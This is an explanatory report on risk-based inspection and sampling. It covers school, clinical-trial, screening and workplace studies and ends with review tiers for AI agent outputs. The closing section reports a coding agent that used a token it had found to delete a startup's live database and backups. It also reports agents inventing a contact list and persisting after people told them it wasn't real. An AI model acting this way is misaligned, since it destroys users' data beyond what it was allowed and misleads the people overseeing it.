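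Ofsted could have learned much more by inspecting a random 5% of the exempt schools every year. This would have meant about 195 inspections a year, roughly half as many as it actually carried out at outstanding schools. Each year's sample would have measured the share of exempt schools that still deserved their outstanding grade to within about seven percentage points. A gradual fall in that share would have suggested that schools were getting worse, while a sudden drop in 2019 would have suggested an effect of the new framework. Inspectors could also have judged some schools under both the old and new criteria.

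### Why a bad ranking looks good

When inspectors review only the items ranked high, they find defects only in those items, so even a bad ranking seems right. Suppose a company has 10,000 items, 2% of them defective, and ranks them by a method no better than chance. It reviews the top 1,000 and finds 20 defects. The other 180 are among the 9,000 items that nobody reviews. The company records 20 defects in the high tier and none in the low tier, although both tiers have the same defect rate.

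The problem gets worse if the company uses these records to improve its ranking. An analyst who treats unreviewed items as sound will conclude that similar items are safe and rank them even lower next time. Leaks, complaints or losses eventually reveal some low-tier defects, but that may take years, and people may never trace a small loss to its cause. The Nelson curve had the same weakness, because engineers who trusted it had little reason to look for damage in equipment that ran below the line.

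During the exemption, Ofsted carried out 2,900 inspections of outstanding schools, and 71% of them ended with the school losing the grade. On its own, that figure could make the risk assessments look very good at picking out weak schools. The table compares these inspections with those of the schools that Ofsted reached in 2021/22, whose data had gone through many risk assessments without raising enough concern to prompt an inspection.

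| Inspections | Kept outstanding | Became good | Fell below good |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the exemption, because of a concern or a significant change | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Previously exempt schools given graded inspections in 2021/22 | 17% | 62% | 21% |

The schools that had not caused enough concern to be picked did no better than the ones Ofsted had picked. Ofsted warns that its selection methods make the two periods hard to compare, and the criteria also differed, so the table does not prove that the risk assessments were useless. But it does show that the 71% was no evidence of their accuracy, because a high rate of bad results among the chosen schools means little without the rate among the others.

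Uneven inspection can also distort overall statistics. Between 2010 and 2024, the share of schools whose latest grade was good or outstanding rose from 68% to 90%. Ofsted thinks schools did improve, but points out that it inspected weaker schools more often, so they had more chances to move up than strong schools had to move down.

### Drawing a low-tier sample

A low-tier sample is a random sample of the items that the rules would otherwise leave unreviewed. An organisation can use it to estimate the low tier's defect rate without relying on the ranking.

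1. List every item in the low tier for the period, including those that software passed automatically.
2. Choose the sample with random numbers after the work is finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the chosen items.
3. Mix the sampled items with high-tier ones, and have reviewers examine them all equally closely without knowing which is which.
4. Divide the number of defects found by the number of items sampled and by the catch rate, to estimate the tier's defect rate.
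5. If the estimate is above the break-even rate, move the tier, or the part of it that contains the defects, to a higher level of review.

In the example with 10,000 items, a sample of 300 from the low tier would contain about six defects. Each sampled item represents 30 items in the tier, so six defects imply about 180 in the whole tier. Adding the 20 in the high tier gives about 200, so the top 10% of the ranking contains about 10% of the defects. A random 10% of the items would contain about the same share, so 300 reviews are enough to show that the ranking does not help find defects.

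The company should weight the results in the same way before using them to revise the ranking. If it pools 1,000 high-tier reviews with 300 low-tier ones without weighting them, the low tier will make up 23% of the data even though it contains 90% of the items.

If reviewers find no defects in 300 items and miss nothing, the rule of three suggests a defect rate of no more than 1%. A company can spread these reviews over a year, at 25 a month, but it has to restart the count if the process changes.

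A sample of the low tier measures common defects well but is poor at finding a few disastrous ones. If five high-consequence items are wrongly ranked among the 9,000, a sample of 300 has only about a 16% chance of including any of them. To find them, the company should search the whole low tier for signs of high consequence, such as a large payment or a connection to safety equipment. Software can often check every item, even if people can review only a few.

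### The elusion test

Lawyers use a version of the low-tier sample when they search for evidence. In a large lawsuit, a company may have to search a million emails and files and hand over the relevant ones. Software scores the documents, and lawyers read those that score high and discard the rest. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

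Suppose lawyers read 100,000 documents and find 60,000 relevant ones. They then sample 1,500 of the 900,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones. This 1% elusion rate implies that the discarded pile contains about 9,000 relevant documents. The search has therefore found about 60,000 of 69,000 relevant documents, or 87%. This share, called recall, probably lies between 80% and 92%, allowing for chance in the sample.

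A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. Suppose in a second case that the lawyers find only 3,000 relevant documents, and a sample of 1,500 from another 900,000 discards contains three more. The elusion rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the rate in the first case. But it implies 1,800 missed documents, so recall is only about 63%. Because that estimate rests on just three documents, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 89%, and the lawyers would need a larger sample to narrow the range.

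The elusion rate matters most for deciding whether reading the rest is worth the cost, and recall for judging whether the ranking works. Neither measure reflects how important the missed documents are. One decisive memo counts the same as a routine email, so lawyers should also read the missed documents in the sample and ask why the software scored them low. If they share an unusual abbreviation, for example, searching for it may uncover many more.

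### When to rank again

A random sample takes time to reveal a change, but some changes are visible as soon as they happen, so an organisation can list events that require it to reconsider a rank immediately. At Anacortes, one such event was a 1995 project that could raise the hydrogen partial pressure in the heat exchangers. Shell, which owned the refinery at the time, did not consider hydrogen attack in its hazard analysis of the project. To prevent such an omission, whoever approves a change should first list the ranks that depend on the old conditions and have somebody recalculate them.

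Ofsted inspected schools after some changes, such as taking on an additional age group. But an outstanding school that became an academy, independent of its local authority, kept its exemption even though it was legally a new school. Academies and free schools, which are also independent of local authorities, made up 45% of exempt schools by the end, compared with 2% of outstanding schools at the beginning. Many schools had also changed head teacher since the inspection that earned them the grade.

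A near miss should also lead to a new ranking, even if its cause seems to be under control. The Anacortes exchangers often leaked during start-up and sometimes caught fire. The leaks came from flanges and gaskets, so they did not reveal the cracks in the steel, but they raised the likely number of deaths because supervisors regularly sent more people to deal with them. The start-up procedure called for one outside operator, and on the day of the accident a supervisor asked for five additional operators. Anyone who re-ranked the exchangers after the earlier leaks would have had reason to raise the consequence rating.

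News of a failure elsewhere may also reveal a failure mode that no local record contains. The engineers should then search for every item exposed to the same conditions, whatever its current rank. Chevron's metallurgists did this for low-silicon steel in 2009, but the refinery did not carry out the inspections. Clarke points out that the refinery kept no auditable log of who approved, deferred or rejected such work, and that the people who proposed it had no way to appeal. A new rank therefore needs a named owner, an inspection date, and a written reason if someone postpones the inspection. Each rank should also have an expiry date, since people will miss some of the events on the list.

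### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Inspection can also tighten and relax automatically according to recent results. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a simple way to do this in 1943 for products that come off a line one at a time. Inspectors start by checking every item. Once they find i good items in a row, they check only a randomly chosen fraction f of the items. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking every item until they again find i good ones in a row.

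To see how much work this takes, let p be the defect rate and suppose that inspectors miss nothing. The average number of items they check before reaching i good ones in a row is

u = [1 − (1 − p)^i] / [p(1 − p)^i].

They then check 1/p items on average before they find a defect. Because they check only a fraction f, about 1/(fp) items go by in that time. The share of all items that they inspect is therefore

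F = (u + 1/p) / (u + 1/(fp)) = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i].

With i = 100, f = 10% and a defect rate of 1%, each cycle begins with about 173 items under full inspection. Inspectors then check 100 of the next 1,000. In total they inspect 273 of 1,173 items, so F is 23%. If they replace every bad item they find with a good one, the defect rate after inspection is p(1 − F), or 0.77%.

| Defect rate before inspection | Share of items inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
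|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The defect rate after inspection peaks at about 1.09%, when the original rate, p, is about 2.1%. Above that, inspectors spend so much time on full inspection that outgoing quality improves again. If p were known and constant, Deming's all-or-none rule would cost less. Dodge's plan is useful when p is unknown or may change, because inspectors don't have to estimate it before they respond.

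The ceiling holds only if inspectors catch every defect. If they catch only 80% and the original defect rate is 5%, they switch back to full inspection less often and still miss some defects during it. The defect rate after inspection is then about 1.5% instead of 0.25%, well above the ceiling.

The sampling fraction f determines how many defects escape before the inspectors react. If they check one item in ten, an average of nine defects get through before they find the first. This average is 1/f − 1, whatever the defect rate. A higher rate only makes the nine escape sooner. At an illustrative $500 per escape, the delay costs $4,500 on average, which may be acceptable. At $50,000 per escape, it costs $450,000, and the company should use a much larger f or keep checking everything.

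### Reduced inspection under MIL-STD-105D

For products that arrive in lots, the US military's 1963 sampling standard, MIL-STD-105D, used similar rules. A buyer started with normal inspection. The buyer moved to reduced inspection, with smaller samples, only if the last ten lots had all passed, the total number of defective items in their samples was within a limit, production was steady, and the responsible authority agreed. If two out of five consecutive lots failed under normal inspection, the buyer moved to tightened inspection and stayed there until five lots in a row had passed.

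For a lot of 1,000 parts with an acceptable quality level of 1%, a buyer using normal inspection examined 80 parts and accepted the lot if no more than two were defective. A supplier whose parts were exactly 1% defective would pass ten lots in a row about 62% of the time. Ten passes alone were therefore weak evidence of better quality, which is why the limit on the total number of defects mattered.

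Under reduced inspection, the sample fell to 32 parts. The buyer accepted the lot if the sample had no more than two defective parts, but if it had exactly two, the buyer went back to normal inspection for the next lot. If the supplier's defect rate rises to 5%, the smaller sample passes a lot about 79% of the time, compared with 23% for the normal one. Each lot also has about a 48% chance of sending the buyer back to normal inspection, so the switch takes about two lots on average. The buyer also had to return to normal inspection if production became irregular, even if no sample had failed.

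The rules allowed a smaller sample only after ten good lots, and one poor result could end it. The Ofsted exemption worked more like Dodge's plan with i = 1 and f = 0, since a single outstanding grade ended routine inspection. When f is zero, nothing is sampled, so no sampled item can trigger a return to full inspection. Ofsted had to rely on its risk assessments to trigger that return, and they had not led it to the 371 schools it inspected in 2021/22.

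## Trials and field studies of risk-based inspection

The Ofsted figures can't show how much harm the exemption did, because inspectors chose which schools to visit and changed their criteria over time. A randomised trial avoids both problems because researchers assign the lighter check at random and then have both groups examined in the same way. Such comparisons exist for medical research, breast screening and workplace safety.

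### Lighter monitoring of clinical trials

A hospital that joins a clinical trial has to follow the trial's protocol, obtain each patient's informed consent and report serious adverse events, such as an unexpected stay in intensive care. The trial's sponsor sends monitors to each hospital, or site, to check that it does. Traditionally, monitors compared the entries on the trial's forms with the patients' medical records, which takes a lot of time.

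In the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites from 11 academic trials to either extensive monitoring or lighter, risk-adapted monitoring. In the extensive group, monitors checked all the data for every patient. In the risk-adapted group, how much they checked depended on the trial's risk class and on how the site was doing.

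In a low-risk trial, monitors visited each site once, checked the consent of all patients recruited by then, and compared key data with the medical records for at least 20% of them. In an intermediate-risk trial, they visited each site early, after its first one or two patients. If they noticed problems, they generally came back at least three times a year and checked key data for at least half of the patients. Otherwise, they came back at least once a year and checked at least 20%.

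Afterwards, auditors who did not know which method a site had received examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They counted the patients with at least one uncorrected major violation, so the study measured escapes directly. Monitors in the extensive group had spent 2.7 times as long on site, yet 64% of their patients had such a violation, compared with 59% in the risk-adapted group. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, the researchers found no real difference between the methods. Based on the 95% confidence interval, extensive monitoring could reduce the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points.

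The saving is real, but lighter monitoring probably did little harm because the additional checks had been achieving little. About 60% of patients had a major violation, when the researchers had planned for 5% to 10%. Violations did not become consistently rarer among a site's later patients, so the monitors' feedback doesn't seem to have prevented them. Brosteanu and colleagues put much of the blame on protocols with complicated or overly specific rules.

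By the time of the audit, 69% of the consent problems that monitors reported had been corrected. But monitors checked consent for most patients in both groups, so ADAMON is a weak test of lighter consent checks.

It is also a weak test of the risk classes. Auditors found major violations for 53% of patients in the three trials classed as low risk, compared with 68% in the other eight. Each trial had its own audit rules, so this gap may not reflect a real difference. The classes also took danger to patients into account, and a dangerous trial is not necessarily prone to errors.

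Risk-adapted monitoring fully checked only a sample of patients, but that was enough to show sponsors how often problems occurred. Monitors found problems with 64% of the patients they fully checked under this method, compared with 62% under extensive monitoring. A sponsor who acted on that rate could have simplified the protocol.

The results for unreported serious adverse events are less reassuring. The main outcome counts a patient with a wrongly dated signature the same as a patient with an unreported serious adverse event. Auditors found 23 unreported events in the extensive group and 50 in the risk-adapted group, or about 3 and 6 per 100 audited patients. The share of patients with any reporting problem was 18% in both groups, apparently because extensive monitoring had turned some missing reports into late ones. These counts don't account for differences between trials and sites, so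 the true gap may be smaller. Even so, a sponsor who adopts risk-adapted monitoring would be wise to keep checking every patient's records for unreported events.

ADAMON also left out high-risk trials, where the risk-adapted plan would have been nearly as intensive as the extensive one. OPTIMON, a French study that had not reported when ADAMON's results appeared, made a similar comparison and was also limited to studies of low to intermediate risk. Leaving out high-risk trials is reasonable, but it means the result depends on putting each trial in the right risk class first.

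### Visits triggered by warning signs

Sponsors can also choose which sites to visit by watching the data each one sends in. A site activates a "trigger" if, for example, it returns too few forms, answers queries slowly, departs from the protocol or reports an unusual number of serious adverse events. Staff can add a trigger for a general concern about a site. Monitors then visit the sites with the most triggers.

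*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether sites chosen because of their triggers were worse than other sites. The study, TEMPER, covered three large cancer trials run from University College London. Each time staff chose a site because of its triggers, the researchers paired it with one that had few triggers but a similar number of patients and a similar length of time in the trial. Monitors visited both, usually within four weeks of each other. The researchers counted the sites where monitors found at least one major or critical problem that the trial's staff did not already know about.

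Monitors found such a problem at 37 of the 42 triggered sites (88%) and 34 of the 42 untriggered ones (81%). The difference of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to 23. Without the paired visits to untriggered sites, the 88% rate of serious problems would have made the triggers look very effective.

More than half of the major problems involved re-consent, which means asking patients to sign a new form after the safety information changes. A review committee that did not know which sites were triggered thought these lapses were mostly unimportant and, before the first analysis, recommended a second calculation that excluded them. In that calculation, monitors found problems at 86% of triggered sites and 60% of untriggered ones, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Critical problems of all kinds were found at 15 triggered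 sites and 8 untriggered ones, but with so few sites this difference is less certain.

Even with a gap of 26 points, targeted visits can miss most problem sites. Suppose a trial has 100 sites and can make 20 visits, and that the 20 sites with the most triggers have problems at the 86% rate and the other 80 at the 60% rate. About 65 sites then have problems. Visiting the 20 sites with the most triggers would find 17 of them, compared with 13 from visiting 20 random sites, and would miss nearly three-quarters of the problem sites. The real gain may be smaller, because the researchers picked comparison sites with especially low trigger scores, while ordinary unvisited sites would include some with middling scores.

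The study had enough visits to reliably detect only differences of 30 points or more. The monitors also knew which sites were triggered, and they checked more consent forms there (a median of 44, compared with 35). This could have exaggerated the difference. However, the difference was larger when re-consent problems were excluded, and the review committee graded the serious findings without knowing which sites they came from.

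A better choice of triggers might improve the ranking. A companion paper, *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites*, explains that the triggers came from current practice, not evidence. Only slow answers to queries, protocol deviations and general concern were even modestly associated with problems on site. Stenning and colleagues found no clear value in two popular triggers, high recruitment and a poor record of returning forms. They found fewer serious problems at sites where the research nurse handled more of the trial's tasks, which was not one of the triggers.

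Central monitoring that uses statistical checks across all sites may work better. According to the trial-protocol guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, it improves several indicators of data quality and has stronger supporting evidence than some other methods.

### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which scans needed two readers. One group of women had their scans read twice as usual, and the software scored the other group's scans from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

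The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with the software and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

In later results, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports these figures and a 44% reduction in reading workload. That is close to the most such a rule can save, because every scan still gets at least one reader and the number of readings can't fall by much more than half.

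Detecting more cancers does not necessarily mean missing fewer harmful ones, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. The expert panel nevertheless thinks that most of the additional detections in MASAI are a real benefit, because these cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These were 12% less common in the group with the software, but the difference was within the range of chance. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether the new method let noticeably more cancers through, and they found no sign that it did. The expert panel also reports a significant rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches.

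This is the best evidence so far that an organisation can cut checks on low-scoring items without more escapes. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out that the software both sorted the scans and advised the radiologists as they read them. Removing a second reader can't by itself find more cancers, so the additional detections must have come from radiologists reading differently, perhaps because of the advice or because they knew that a scan had a high score. A clinic that hid the advice and used the scores only to remove readers might find fewer cancers than before.

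*Performance across different versions* tested how well the score alone ranks scans, using old Norwegian mammograms with known outcomes. The software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. The other 55% of interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some of them were probably too small to see at the time, so a second reader would not have caught them all.

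A newer version gave the top score to 94% of the cancers found at screening, but still to only 45% of the interval cancers. A developer who tested it only on cancers that radiologists had caught would see a clear improvement and not learn that it was no better on interval cancers.

### Which workplaces to inspect

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that aimed inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it listed the workplaces that had the highest rates two years earlier. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly picked which ones to inspect.

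Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this lottery in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* to compare workplaces that had been equally likely to be inspected. The lists from 2001 to 2010 gave them about 16,000 cases. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They value this benefit at roughly $125,000 per inspection, about 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

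The evidence for this 9% reduction is weaker than it looks. By the fourth year after the lottery, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces it had picked, but also 28% of those it hadn't, so a direct comparison of the two groups understates the effect of an inspection. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, that comparison shows a reduction of about 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is barely statistically significant. The 9% estimate adjusts for which workplaces were actually inspected.

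Arnold Ventures, a funder of the study, was more cautious. Its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, uses an analysis that covers four years and does not adjust for inspections in the comparison group. In that analysis, the reduction is 3% for workplaces picked in the lottery (p = 0.07), and an inspection averts 0.8 injuries instead of 2.4. Arnold Ventures called the findings highly suggestive but "not yet strong evidence". An earlier study in California makes a real effect more likely. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers report that random inspections there cut injury rates by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%.

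Employers reported the injuries themselves, so an inspection could have changed what they wrote down instead of what happened. When the researchers excluded workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated effect was slightly larger. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out under-reporting that OSHA never noticed.

### Better targeting in simulation

Johnson and colleagues then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections at different workplaces. They trained statistical models on half of the workplaces in the lottery and used the models to rank the other half. To estimate the effect of an inspection at the workplaces a new rule would have chosen, they compared those that OSHA had picked at random with those it hadn't. They repeated this with 250 different splits of the data and scaled up the results to OSHA's full lists.

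| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest recent injury rates, with random selection (actual programme) | 1 |
| Most injuries in the past (simulated) | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by a model (simulated) | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction predicted by a model (simulated) | 2.2 |

The simple rule, based on four years of past injuries, achieves about three-quarters of the best rule's gain. Conversable Economist attributes this to yearly swings in injury rates. A workplace with one bad accident may top the list two years later, after it has fixed the cause, but four bad years probably indicate a lasting problem.

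Size probably matters too. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, but the models predict the number of injuries. Suppose a workshop with 50 workers has 12 serious injuries a year per 100 workers, and a warehouse with 1,000 workers has 8. The workshop ranks higher by rate, but it has 6 injuries a year and the warehouse has 80. If an inspection prevents 9% of them, it averts about half an injury a year at the workshop and about seven at the warehouse. Ranking by number is closer to the break-even rule, which depends on the total loss a check would avert.

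The researchers put the value of better targeting at up to $850 million over the decade. To check whether OSHA could have made the predictions in time, they trained models only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar, which makes it less likely that the gain depends on hindsight.

Still, no inspector used the new rules, and the estimates assume that the models work as well on workplaces outside the lottery as on those inside it. The researchers could test this for predictions of injuries, which were about equally accurate in both groups. They could not test it for predictions of how much an inspection would reduce injuries, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

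The simulation also assumes that employers would not react to a new rule. Under the old rule, workplaces just above the cut-off for the priority list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces near the cut-off that OSHA did not select, injuries in the following year were the same on both sides, so the threat of inspection alone seems to have had no effect. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 12% in either direction, so a deterrent effect as large as the 9% effect of an inspection could easily have gone undetected. Employers also had little reason to react, since OSHA changed the cut-offs most years and did not tell them they were on a list. A fixed, published rule might change behaviour more, for better or worse. Employers who knew they were safe from inspection could become careless, and employers near the top could hide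 injuries.

OSHA could have settled much of this with a trial. The programme had 81 local offices, and OSHA could have randomly assigned some of them to use a new rule, then compared injuries across each office's whole area, including at workplaces nobody inspected.

A better ranking would not reach workplaces missing from the lists. OSHA surveyed only certain hazardous industries, and for most of the period only workplaces with at least 40 employees. An audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012), found that the programme excluded some of the industries and workplaces with the most serious injuries. The hospital teams had the same problem when their FMEA left out missed doses. The simulation only reordered the existing list, so it doesn't measure how much OSHA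 would gain by extending it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Did the ranking predict defects? | Did anyone measure escapes? | Was the effect observed or simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Not tested | Yes, auditors examined both groups | Observed |
| TEMPER | Barely, or moderately without re-consent problems | Yes, at the matched sites with few triggers | Observed |
| MASAI | Well for cancers found at screening, less well for interval cancers (Norwegian data) | Yes, by counting interval cancers | Observed |
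| US workplace inspections | Yes, predictions explained about 70% of the variation in injuries | Partly, at listed workplaces without an inspection | Observed for an inspection, simulated for better targeting |

The rankings worked best when they used direct evidence of the defect. The mammography software examines the scan itself, and the injury models use each workplace's own injury record. TEMPER's triggers mostly tracked how promptly and completely a site sent in its data, but many of the problems that monitors found were in consent forms kept at the site, which can be wrong even when the data arrive on time. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three cases, but it would also account for the modest success of one trigger, protocol deviations, which are themselves a kind of violation.

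ADAMON shows that an organisation can save effort even with a poor ranking, provided that the checks it drops weren't achieving much. This result doesn't carry over to a process where the checks are effective. Before an organisation relies on a trial of lighter checking, it should find out how many defects the full check was catching and getting corrected. If that number is very small, redesigning the process may help more than fine-tuning the inspections.

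All of these studies are more informative about common failures than about rare ones. Suppose a disastrous error affects one patient in 1,000 under full checking, and lighter checking doubles the rate. With about 800 audited patients in each group, ADAMON would have had, on average, about one case under full checking and two under lighter checking, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A trial needs about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling, and more if errors cluster within hospitals. MASAI was large enough, with about 40,000 women in each group in its first analysis alone, and the severe failure in screening, a missed cancer, is common enough to count.

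For an error that affects one item in 100,000, each group would need about 2.4 million items. The workplace study has the same limit, because it counted injuries that keep people off work, which averaged between four and five a year at workplaces not chosen in the lottery. It could not have shown whether a change in targeting made an accident like the one at Anacortes more likely. When failures are that rare and serious, an organisation can't wait for a trial to show which checks are safe to drop.

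## Sorting AI agent outputs into review tiers

Companies that use AI agents are already dropping checks without first running a trial, because the agents produce more work than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it makes it part of the product.

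By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written and produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

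This did not visibly harm the code. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. As in the ADAMON trial, the dropped checks may have achieved little. But these measures miss unnoticed defects, and defects are more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people read the code. The study also covers a single company, where developers chose when to start using AI.

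Review is far rarer inside the companies that build the most advanced models. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from voluntary company reports that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity.

He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review. Otherwise, the choice depends on who is busy that day. To decide in advance, a company has to define what counts as one item, rate how likely an error is and how serious its consequences would be, and then choose when to check the item.

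### Choosing the unit of review

A reviewer can examine a single action (such as a payment), a finished output (such as a report), or a whole task from request to final result. Reviewing single actions gives people a chance to stop a harmful one, but it creates the most work, and reviewers can miss harm that builds up over many steps.

Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $5,000, and an agent pays a $60,000 invoice in thirteen equal instalments. Each is about $4,600, so none needs approval. If the invoice is fraudulent, the company loses $60,000 even though every payment complied with its rule. Someone reviewing the whole task would have seen that the payments totalled $60,000.

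Errors can build up in a similar way when agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. The others treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A reviewer who checked each action separately would have had little reason to stop an agent from creating an empty file.

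Reid and colleagues recommend checking the final output against the user's original request, as well as checking each agent's part. They also cite a study of agents that planned, carried out and criticised work in turn. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. For long tasks, a short review of the plan may therefore prevent more errors than the same time spent reviewing later steps.

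The unit should also include the setting. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies how insurers could price losses caused by agents. Its unit is one customer, one task and the log of what the agent did, because the same database change can be harmless for one customer and catastrophic for another.

A company needs to control each dangerous action individually, because a review of the whole task comes too late if one step has already destroyed something. It also needs to review important outputs when they are finished and keep running totals of payments, deletions and the like.

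### Rating the consequence

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that customers used the software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and that some could not operate without it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

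The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised allowed such deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's system required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The Verge cautions that some details come from the agent's own account, and reports that the data was eventually recovered.

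The case illustrates five factors that affect the consequence of an agent's error.

**Reversibility.** People can limit the loss from a mistaken action if they can undo it. Xu and colleagues multiply the rest of an action's risk score by its irreversibility, so a fully reversible action scores zero however many records it affects. In their tests, removing irreversibility from the score weakened the ranking of risks more than removing reach or uncertainty did. This is modest support because their loss figures come from rules they wrote themselves, not from insurance claims.

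Their score also treats reading data as harmless. That is reasonable for the reading itself, but an agent that has read private records may later put them in an email, and the company can't undo that disclosure. The company should rate the email by what the agent has had access to as well as what it was supposed to write.

**Reach** is the number of records, accounts or people that one action can affect. Correcting a customer's address affects one person, while deleting a storage volume can affect every customer.

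**Access rights.** The PocketOS agent was working on a problem in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. Anyone judging the task by its description would probably have rated it low, but the token also worked on the live system. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that the possible damage depends on what an agent can do, and that a warning in its instructions does not reduce it. A company should therefore list every credential the agent could find, including those in files it can read. Removing an unnecessary permission often takes less work than reviewing how the agent uses it.

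A company that counts only its own costs will set the loss, L, too low and review too little. The PocketOS outage, for example, also hurt the rental businesses that depended on the software. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for such losses.

The harm an error does can depend on how soon someone notices it. Suppose a wrong price loses a shop $200 a day. If customers complain on the first day, the error costs $200, but if nobody notices for 90 days, it costs $18,000. Quick discovery helps only if there is still time to prevent some of the harm. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so no one could have stepped in once it began.

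A company can't estimate the possible loss from every action, but it can sort actions into broad bands, such as losses below $100, from $100 to $10,000, and above $10,000. Actions that could injure someone need their own band, for the same reason that the Action Priority table puts severity first.

### Rating the likelihood

The type of task gives a first estimate of how often an agent will be wrong. Reid and colleagues say agents work best where software can check the result and errors surface quickly, as in much of programming. They say agents do worse in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the answer, and in long-range planning, where early mistakes affect later steps.

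The company can improve this estimate with the agent's record, the share of its past outputs that reviewers found defective. A short clean record is weak evidence. By Laplace's rule, an agent with 20 correct outputs out of 20 has about a 4.5% chance of getting the next one wrong. The record also has to come from the same kind of work. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another. A new model or a major change to the agent's instructions should restart the record.

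Novelty matters because even a long track record may not cover an unfamiliar case. An agent may have processed thousands of domestic invoices correctly and still misread its first foreign one. The company should review that invoice as if the agent had no track record.

Test coverage is the share of an output's possible faults that automated tests would expose. Suppose 10% of an agent's code changes are defective, and the tests catch 70% of the defects without rejecting any good changes. Of every 100 changes, 93 pass, including three defective ones, so a change that passes has about a 3.2% chance of being defective. If the tests don't run the changed code, a change that passes still has a 10% chance of being defective.

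Tests that an agent writes for its own work may repeat its misunderstanding of the task. A second AI model is not fully independent either. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

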